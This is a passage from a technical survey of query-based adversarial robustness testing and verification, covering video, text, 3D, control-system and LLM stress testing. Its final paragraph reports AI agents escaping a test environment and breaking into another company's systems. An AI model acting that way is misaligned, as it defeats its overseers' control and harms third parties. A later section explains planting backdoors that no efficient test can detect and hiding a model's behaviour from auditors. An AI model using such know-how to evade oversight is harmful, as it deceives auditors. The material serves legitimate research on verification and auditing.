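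As an attack, the game method would find reasonably small changes on small images, but on large ones it would run out of queries long before its competitors. None of these competitors tries to compute a lower bound. Zhou and colleagues describe RLGPA as a heuristic, not a global optimiser, so its failure on an image doesn't show whether that image is safe.

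## Applying the method to video, text, 3D data and sequential systems

The game can use inputs other than images, as long as there are parts for a player to choose between, small changes to make to those parts, and a measure of how large the changes are. Researchers who applied the idea to other inputs had to choose all three again, and most dropped the two-player structure.

| Input | Feature | Move | Size of a change |
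|---|---|---|---|
| Video | The motion between two adjacent frames | Alter one entry of that motion | Distance between motion patterns |
| Text | A word | Replace it with another word | Distance between the words' vectors |
| 3D object | A point that influences the network | Remove it | Number of points removed |
| Simulated flight | None | Choose the random events of the next second | How improbable the events are |
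| Prompt for a language model | A sensor reading, an example, a phrasing | Drop it, add noise or reword it | Often none |

### Video

Wu and Kwiatkowska applied the same game to video. Their features come from *optical flow*, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two adjacent frames, with one flow for each pair. The feature player picks a flow, and the pixel player raises or lowers one of its entries by a fixed step. The program then applies the altered flow to the original frames to make a new video for the network.

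In the network, VGG16 processes one frame per second of video, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier frames, processes the results in order and classifies the action. The videos came from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of human activity. In one example, the network recognised a long jump with 100% confidence, but after a barely visible change to the flow, it classified the clip as floor gymnastics with 86% confidence.

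For the upper bound, Wu and Kwiatkowska replaced tree search with a search that follows an estimated gradient. It changes one pixel at a time and compares the effects on the flow, on the features from VGG16 and on the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the correct class. The estimate is a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{loss}}{\|\Delta\,\text{features}\|}\times\frac{\|\Delta\,\text{features}\|}{\|\Delta\,\text{flow}\|}=\frac{\Delta\,\text{loss}}{\|\Delta\,\text{flow}\|}$$

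This search needs only the network's output. The paper presents the formula in terms of the network's internals, but the features cancel out. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels requires at least 50,176 queries, and computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame.

The lower bound comes from A*. The paper gives both bounds for two videos, using the L2 distance between flows:

| Video | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio |
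|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 (1,000 iterations) | 5,670.31 (20 iterations) | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 (1,500 iterations) | 2,100.45 (20 iterations) | 14 |

Both ratios are smaller than the one for the MNIST digit, which was above 200, but the lower bounds are doubtful. A* here uses the same estimate of the remaining distance for every node, so it works outwards from the original. One flow has at least 50,176 entries that can each go up or down, which puts more than 100,000 altered flows one step away. A thousand iterations can't cover them all, so the search can prove a lower bound of at most √2 steps. To reach 52.95, the steps would have to be longer than 37 units, or the search must have skipped most of the moves. The covering radius for a single flow is 112 steps, so no positive bound remains for flows between the grid points, whatever the step size. The paper nevertheless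 calls changes below the bound "absolutely safe".

Measuring distance by optical flow is also a problem, because any two motionless videos have zero flow. A video of a still cat and a video of a still dog are therefore at distance 0. At best, the guarantee covers only videos made from the original frames. It also requires a bound on how much those frames change per unit of flow, because the Lipschitz constant applies to the frames. Wu and Kwiatkowska leave the relation between flow and frame changes open.

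Their test of brightness is easier to interpret. Each move brightens a whole frame by one step, and after ten iterations the lower bound for the hammer throw was 548.68, this time measured on the pixels. This is the L2 distance produced by raising every entry of two colour frames by 1, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The only brightness change below the bound is therefore raising one frame by one level, which nobody would notice. But this version of the problem is much more manageable, because a ten-second video has ten brightness settings to vary instead of 1.5 million pixel entries, and steps of 1 skip no possible values, since stored pixel values are whole numbers.

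### Text

Text has no pixel values to adjust slightly, but text classifiers first convert each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the safe radius in the embedding space. The features are words, a move replaces one word with another, and the distance is measured between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement.

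Monte Carlo tree search provides the upper bound without a second player. The first level of the tree changes one word and the second changes two. The search favours replacements that most reduce the network's confidence. It considers only the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words, and a filter removes replacements that don't fit the grammar. The search requires access to the embedding and the network's confidences, but not to the rest of the network.

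Computing the lower bound requires white-box access to the network. Two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, enclose each layer's output between linear functions and propagate these bounds to the network's output. Neither tool needs a Lipschitz constant, the weakest part of the image method.

La Malfa and colleagues tested 100 texts from each of two film review collections (IMDB and SST) and two news collections (AG News and NEWS). The next table gives their averages for replacing a single word, using GloVe embeddings that represent each word as 50 numbers. Distances are fractions of the embedding's diameter, the greatest distance possible in it.

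| Collection | Lower bound | Upper bound | Successful replacements, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% |

The upper bounds look very high mostly because of the averaging. When the search found no replacement that changed the answer, La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter, 1, for that word. If the last column is the share of words with a successful replacement, then 62.6% of the SST words count as 1, and the remaining 37.4% must average about 0.05 to give 0.646. The same calculation gives between 0.04 and 0.06 for the other three collections. So where the search succeeded, it found errors quite close to the original word, and the gap to the lower bound is far smaller than the averages in the table.

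For certain words in IMDB reviews, with a small embedding, the lower bound exceeded the diameter of the embedding space, so no replacement for such a word can change that network's answer. But the bounds shrink quickly as embeddings grow. On SST, a convolutional network's average bound fell from 0.278 with 5 numbers per word to 0.002 with 100.

Unlike images, text can also be proved safe against single-word replacements by trying them all, because a vocabulary is finite. La Malfa and colleagues cut SST reviews to at most 25 words. Trying 10,000 replacements for each word in a 25-word review takes 250,000 queries, and if none changes the classification, the review is safe against all of those replacements. The check needs neither the network's weights nor a Lipschitz constant. It becomes impractical when two words are replaced at once, because there are then 30 billion combinations.

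The value of such a proof depends on whether nearby words mean the same thing. La Malfa and colleagues point out that GloVe can place "good" and "bad" close together because both appear in sentences like "the movie was good". A network is right to change its answer when "bad" replaces "good", so for text, the assumption that nearby inputs belong to the same class can fail after a single word is replaced. Some of their examples are clearly errors, though. One network classified "this is art paying homage to art" as a positive review but switched to negative when "graffiti" replaced "art".

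### 3D objects

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, studied networks that recognise objects from 3D data, such as the points that a car's laser scanner records. They count how many points they must remove to cause an error. They argue that moving every point slightly would be a poor test because it can destroy the shape that makes the object recognisable.

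For 3D point clouds, the features are based on how the networks process points. PointNet, which reads the points directly, computes 1,024 numbers for each point and keeps only the largest value in each position across all points. Removing a point that supplies none of these maxima has no effect. The other points are called *critical points*, and a cloud of 2,048 points typically has 450 to 500 of them. The search removes critical points as long as this doesn't raise the network's confidence in the right answer. Once the network makes an error, the search restores every point that didn't need to be removed.

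Finding the critical points normally requires access to the network's internals. Wicker and Kwiatkowska offer a proof that queries are enough for PointNet if the later layers have no zero weights, since removing a critical point must then change the output. The condition is too weak, because the effects of removing a point can cancel out or be blocked by a ReLU unit. In practice, the black-box version did as well as the one with internal access on objects from KITTI, a set of recordings from a self-driving car, but took 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1.

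The main result is a comparison with removing points at random, which earlier work had used to argue that PointNet was robust. It covers 200 objects from ModelNet40, a standard collection of 3D shapes:

| Accuracy | No points removed | 25% removed at random | 25% removed by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| VoxNet | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% |

The accuracy of VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes, fell to 0% after the search removed 6.5% of the input. In one case, PointNet classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after 32 of his 2,048 points were removed. Random removal is clearly a poor test of the worst case. But the worst case found by the search is a set of scattered points, whereas a lamp post in front of a pedestrian hides one connected strip, so we can't infer from these figures how often real obstructions would cause such errors.

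The paper also claims that the search finds the smallest possible removal if it tries every order of the critical points. That isn't quite right, because the search skips any point whose removal raises the confidence, and removing two such points together might cause an error. The guarantee would also have no practical use, because there are about $10^{1000}$ orders of 450 points but only about $10^{616}$ ways to remove points from the whole cloud. It would be quicker to test every possible removal.

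### Failures of control systems

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure of a system that makes a series of decisions. In an aircraft's collision avoidance system, for example, other aircraft and the pilots respond to each decision. Knowing only that a failure is possible isn't very informative for such a system, because another pilot can nearly always make a collision unavoidable.

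Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, run the system inside a simulator with a probability model of everything that can disturb it. At each time step $t$, the search picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a turn by the other aircraft. Its rewards are

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

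Here $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $d$ is the *miss distance*, which for aircraft is how close they came. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. The reward in the image game has no such guide, though the confidence margin could serve as one.

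The likeliest failure and the smallest change can be the same thing. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a run of fixed length, then,

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)= -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t x_t^2+\text{constant}$$

and the most likely failure is the one with the smallest L2 distance from an undisturbed run. With other probability models the two come apart. A sharp turn may be a large change and yet quite common, while a small change that pilots never make would count for little.

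"Black box" also has a different meaning here. The collision avoidance system was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, but the testers controlled the simulator around it. Each move in their tree search is a seed for the simulator's random number generator, rather than a directly chosen disturbance. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds. The number of possible seeds is enormous, so the search adds new ones slowly and mostly revisits those it has already tried.

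Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which has since become an international standard. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react to the first warning. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. In the other 82, they say, a collision may have been impossible or the search may have missed it. The results went to the developers of ACAS X while the system was still changing. The image game is not known to have had as much practical use.

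This approach can also work without tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose the disturbances, discovered failures more efficiently than tree search, and that those failures were more likely to occur.

### Language models and agents

The recent work most similar to the image game comes from adaptive stress testing. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, test language models that make decisions for a vehicle or robot. In their driving example, they freeze the traffic at one moment and vary the description the model receives. The search has nine moves, including removing a sensor reading, adding noise, shuffling the details and changing the instructions from cautious to aggressive driving. They use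 "black-box" in a stricter sense than the game papers, since the tester sees only the model's decisions, not its confidences. They measure uncertainty by asking the model several times and checking how much its decisions vary.

Each move earns the resulting increase in undesirable behaviour, $U$. The rewards along a path of $K$ moves therefore add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U(s_{k+1})-U(s_k)\big)=U(s_{K+1})$$

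because $U$ starts at 0. Only the final description matters, and nothing in the sum favours small or likely changes. The search looks for the worst behaviour it can reach, not the nearest error.

The driving example has only 240 prompt settings, so one could test them all. With five answers per setting, 20 traffic situations take 24,000 calls to the model, which Chakraborty and colleagues say can cost upwards of $100. They use tree search to avoid that expense. Even the full test would not prove safety, because the model's answers vary. If the model makes a dangerous decision one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of the five answers.

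Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, come closer to the idea of a neighbourhood. They add irrelevant but coherent context to multiple-choice questions and test whether the model still answers correctly. A classifier checks that the question keeps its meaning, and the new text may exceed the original length only by a set factor. These two limits take the place of a distance. Across four sets of questions, the added context lowered performance by about 45% on average. They reject Monte Carlo tree search because it requires extra computation, which is a good reason, and because every node has a fixed number of branches, which is a weaker one, since a search must still decide which branches to explore more.

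*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find kinds of failure rather than single failures. Each node is a question with a checked answer. At each step, the search either writes a question on a new topic or varies an existing one, for instance by changing a name. It favours questions whose variants often make the model fail, and a clustering step then groups the failures by their apparent cause. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, between 71% and 90% of the generated questions led to errors, depending on the benchmark that supplied the first questions. The range for AutoDetect, an earlier automated method, was 38% to 67%. These percentages measure how well the search finds weak spots, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

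None of these three methods provides a lower bound or any other proof that failures are absent, and none has a second player. The two-player game seems to have had few direct successors after the video paper. Testing is also not a main use of tree search with language models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) divides the applications of Monte Carlo tree search into improving a model's answers and generating training data.

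When the two players cooperate, a single-player search can replace the game without loss. The competitive game would be harder to replace, because it could measure how much protection a developer gains by fixing some parts of a prompt and leaving others open to change, which a single-player search doesn't address.

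## What queries alone can and cannot establish

Queries are enough to find an adversarial example, but a safety claim also covers the images that nobody has queried.

### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose a tester queries a finite number of images near $\alpha$, sees no error, and declares the network safe within distance $d$. Assume for now that each entry of an image can take any value between 0 and 1. We can then build a second network that gives the same answers to these queries but makes an error on some other image within distance $d$ of $\alpha$.

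Pick any unqueried point $b$ in the region, and let $s$ be the L1 distance from $b$ to the nearest queried point. The function

$$t(x)=\max\!\big(0,\;1-\|x-b\|_1/s\big)$$

is shaped like a tent, with height 1 at $b$ and 0 at every queried point. Now add a large multiple of $t$ to the network's score for a wrong class, before it converts its scores to probabilities. The new network errs at $b$, and the tester's results stay exactly the same. The tent is also cheap to build. Each difference $|x_i-b_i|$ takes two ReLU units and the maximum takes one more, so a digit of 784 pixels needs only 1,569 extra units.

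Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because identical answers lead to identical next queries. Since $b$ can be as close to $\alpha$ as we like, the tester hasn't established any safe radius, however small.

Random queries don't help much either. If there are $K$ separate places for a tent, there is at least one that $m$ queries hit with probability at most $m/K$. With a million queries and a trillion places, that probability is at most one in a million.

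The region contains finitely many digital images, but a narrow enough spike in the network's output can change the classification of just one of them. Without further information about the network, a tester therefore has to query every image in the region to rule this out.

### How many queries a Lipschitz constant requires

A Lipschitz constant rules out narrow tents, because it limits how fast the confidence can change. Queries cannot confirm such a constant, so suppose that a trustworthy source supplies one. Take a network with two classes, both with constant $\hbar$, and suppose that every query returns class A with full confidence, the best possible case for the tester. The one-query certificate is then

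$$R=\frac{1}{2\hbar}$$

so each query clears a ball of radius $R$.

The balls must cover the whole region. Otherwise, a network's confidence in A could be 1 at every queried point and fall at rate $\hbar$ with the distance to the nearest one. This network has the right constant and classifies every queried point correctly, but it errs at every point farther than $R$ from all the queries because its confidence in A is below one half there.

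The volume of a ball in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$th power of its radius, so covering a region of radius $d$ takes at least $(d/R)^n$ queries. The table gives this minimum, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1.

| Radius of the region | 2 pixels | 10 pixels | 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 $R$ | 2 | 2 | about 2,400 |
| 1.1 $R$ | 2 | 3 | about $10^{32}$ |
| 2 $R$ | 4 | 1,024 | about $10^{236}$ |
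| 10 $R$ | 100 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{784}$ |

For a digit, the first query clears a ball of radius $R$, and even a region 10% wider is out of reach.

Under L-infinity the jump is more abrupt. The region is a cube with $2^n$ corners, and any two corners differ by $2d$ in at least one entry. As soon as $d$ exceeds $R$, no ball can contain two corners, so the tester needs at least $2^n$ queries. Black and white pixels lower this bound somewhat because their values can change in only one direction. But a digit with 100 grey pixels whose values can change in both directions still needs at least $2^{100}$ queries, about $10^{30}$.

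Using features only to order the search doesn't change these numbers. A SIFT map may lead to an error sooner, which improves the upper bound on the safe radius. But if there is no error, the tester has to cover the same region whatever the query order.

Restricting which pixels may change reduces the number of queries needed. If only ten pixels can change, a region of radius $2R$ may need as few as 1,024 queries. However, the proof covers only changes to those ten pixels, and there are about $2\times10^{22}$ ways to choose ten pixels from a digit. Dividing the digit into ten equal features leaves about 78 pixels in each, so each feature still needs at least $2^{78}$ queries, or about $3\times10^{23}$.

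### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a tent in exactly the spot that a tester missed, but someone could put one there deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how the company that trains a classifier can hide a *backdoor* in it, a secret way to change the classifier's answer for any input by slightly altering that input. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the dishonest trainer later sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

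The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether the fine detail of its input contains a valid signature. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original classifier.

Under the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can efficiently forge signatures, no efficient tester can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even with query access to both. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

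Suppose the original classifier is perfectly robust. The backdoored version has an adversarial example close to every input, yet any efficient query-based test will almost certainly give the same outcome for both. A safety claim based on such a test therefore depends on trusting whoever trained the network. The result doesn't suggest that honestly trained networks contain backdoors, and it doesn't invalidate any errors a tester has found.

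A valid Lipschitz constant could rule out the backdoor, because the backdoor makes the network's answer change over a very short distance. But a dishonest trainer can supply a constant that is correct for the original classifier and false for the altered one. To detect the false constant with queries, a tester would have to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

Even access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues plant backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and prove that no efficient tester can detect them, even with the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that two other problems are computationally hard, one about lattices and one about finding hidden structure in random data.

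This limits white-box verification too. A sound verifier can never certify a backdoored network at a radius that includes the backdoor. If it could quickly certify honest networks from the same training procedure, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. So it must fail or run for a very long time on nearly all the honest networks as well.

Some backdoors are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. If training can learn the secret trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The result doesn't cover the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues because they don't rely on labels. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and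 obtaining those is the hard part for a tester with only queries.

### Checking a finite set of images

Queries can give a complete guarantee when the claim covers few enough images. A digit image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, so there are 199,920 ways to change exactly one pixel. At 10,000 queries per second, checking them all takes 20 seconds, and the result needs no Lipschitz constant. Changing exactly two pixels gives about 20 billion images, which would take 23 days to check, and changing exactly three would take about 4,200 years.

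Another option is to restrict the changes to a family such as rotations or shifts. VeriVis, the tool presented in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), does this with only black-box access. There are infinitely many rotation angles, but pixel positions and values are discrete, so many angles produce the same image. VeriVis works out which distinct images a transformation can produce and queries the network only on those. For example, shifting a picture by up to three whole pixels in each direction gives 49 images, including the original. Checking them takes at most 49 queries, however large the network is.

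In tests on fifteen vision systems, five of them commercial services, VeriVis verified an average of about 31.7% of the test images and found thousands of violations. The proofs cover only the images that the software generates. They do not cover a rotated picture with one other pixel changed, or a photograph from a tilted camera, where the lighting and perspective may differ. But VeriVis's check is feasible, unlike the game's full-grid check for a digit.

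### Bounding the error rate

If a tester can accept a small chance of error, random sampling can bound it. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the images in a region are errors. The chance that $m$ independent random samples all miss them is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

With 3,000 clean samples, $p$ is 0.0998%, so the tester can rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out one error in a million takes about three million clean samples. The number of pixels doesn't enter the formula.

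Queries can miss small regions of errors, so finding no errors is limited evidence of safety. In the two-pixel example with a small island of errors, a grid with steps of 0.1 missed the island. The island takes up about 0.76% of the region of radius 0.6, so random sampling would find it after about 130 queries on average. But a ball with a tenth of the region's radius fills one part in $10^{10}$ of the region when there are ten pixels, and one part in $10^{784}$ when there are 784. Three thousand samples without an error don't rule out many such balls of errors, and an attacker would look for them.

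Sampling is more useful for random disturbances such as sensor noise, as long as the samples follow the same distribution as the noise. The error rate is then the quantity of interest.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a competing tool that relies on queries. SobolBox spreads its queries evenly over the region, then searches near the most extreme outputs. If the observed range of outputs contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

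Of the 204 properties SobolBox reported as safe, 203 came from problem sets with at most five inputs. On a set with 30 inputs, it found 203 of the 662 known violations and reported no properties as safe. It received two penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples in the whole competition. Dense sampling can evidently work well with a handful of inputs, but these results are little evidence of how well it would work on photographs.

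Another approach in the competition, *conformal prediction*, uses sampled outputs to estimate a range that should contain new outputs with a chosen probability. The team behind the tool NNV uses it for larger networks and acknowledges that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Certifying a different classifier

Randomised smoothing, a defence by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, works without the network's Lipschitz constant by changing the classifier. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A narrow tent has almost no effect on the result because very few noisy copies land in it.

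If the noise has a bell-curve distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry, and a share $p$ above one half of all possible noisy copies get the winning class, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction $p$ of a normal distribution lies. In the worst case, all the opposing votes lie beyond a flat boundary at this distance from the image. Moving the image to the boundary would reduce the winning class to half the votes.

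The 3,000 samples support a much stronger guarantee here. If every noisy copy gets the class that the tester chose beforehand, $p$ is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is 3.09. With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.5, which covers changing any two black pixels of a digit to white. The game's best published lower bound for an MNIST digit was 0.012, but that was for an ordinary classifier, and the radius of 1.5 assumes that every copy gets the same class under heavy noise.

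The certificate requires only queries, however many pixels the image has. It doesn't apply to the original network, so whoever deploys the system must also deploy the vote, which takes many queries per image. Accuracy also drops if the network handles noise badly.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar use of noise against backdoors. The noise works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. But a trainer who knows how much noise the defender plans to add can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, and defending against those may take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

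### What white-box verifiers can now prove

With access to the weights, a verifier can prove robustness directly. As Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues explain in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers use *branch and bound*. The verifier computes a range for every unit in the network that covers all inputs in the region. If the output ranges are too wide to prove robustness, it picks a ReLU unit and treats its two cases, on and off, separately, which gives tighter ranges in each. It keeps splitting, possibly into exponentially many cases, until it has ruled out an error in every case or found one.

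Each run of these tools determines only whether a given region is safe, so finding a safe radius takes a series of runs. Elsaleh and colleagues solved such sequences of related problems up to 1.9 times faster by reusing combinations of cases that earlier runs had excluded.

In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

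| Problem set | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (300 units) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be certifiable | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The ACAS Xu problems use networks of the size that early constraint-based verifiers could handle. Ladner and colleagues recall that these problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and that some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The old objection that white-box verification can't handle networks as large as VGG16 is now largely outdated, at least for small changes.

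The totals don't measure the share of ordinary images a verifier can certify, because the organisers of each set choose the problems. The transformer set, for example, leaves out most images with known adversarial examples as well as those that are easy to verify. Results on complete test sets are more informative. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and safe when each entry could change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, a network of the same design reached 35%, and its ordinary accuracy was only 57%.

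Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that other programs can check.

### What a small distance leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the property someone specified. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, call $L_k$ distances surrogate metrics for similarity, and these distances can be poor surrogates.

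Raising every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, and people would see the same picture, slightly brighter. Turning eight black pixels white gives almost the same distance, 2.83, but a line of eight white pixels is enough to give some 1s the top bar of a 7. A radius large enough to include the brightening can therefore also include images that should be classified differently. A proof for a much smaller radius would not cover the brightening or most shifts and rotations. Combining a small radius with separate checks for these transformations covers more of what people regard as the same picture.

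The guarantee also holds for only one image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this *local* robustness, as distinct from *global* robustness, which covers the whole input space. A tester can generalise a little by sampling. If 100 randomly chosen images all have a certificate at some radius, then with 95% confidence at most 3% of images from the same source lack one. This bound does not cover images from a different source, such as a new camera or a snowy road.

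A deployed system has parts besides the network, and it can fail when the network's answer is stable but wrong. In engineering, certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no method for this kind of certification existed for machine-learning software. A "certified radius" for a photograph could contribute evidence for certification, but it is a far narrower claim.

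### Access in AI audits

What queries can establish now matters in practice for audits of large AI systems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and predicts that access to internals will matter more as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators also tend to get days rather than weeks for their evaluations.

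*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would really behave. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that black-box methods become more desirable as companies disclose less about their models.

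Queries show real behaviour only if the company answers them with the system it deploys. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, test a case where this fails because the developer sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. In their experiments with small classifiers, whether the auditor could detect this depended on access to the hidden layers.

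In two other tests, the most useful resource depended on the task. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. For detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the hidden layers was crucial, but deeper access added little. The fairness result is consistent with sampling statistics, since the gap between two groups is a difference of averages, which random queries estimate well.

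Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as less access for more queries. That is reasonable for estimating an average or searching for failures, but not for showing that a large region contains no failures, because a hidden tent or backdoor can remain undetected after any practical number of queries.

Some investigators can't query the model at all. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved.
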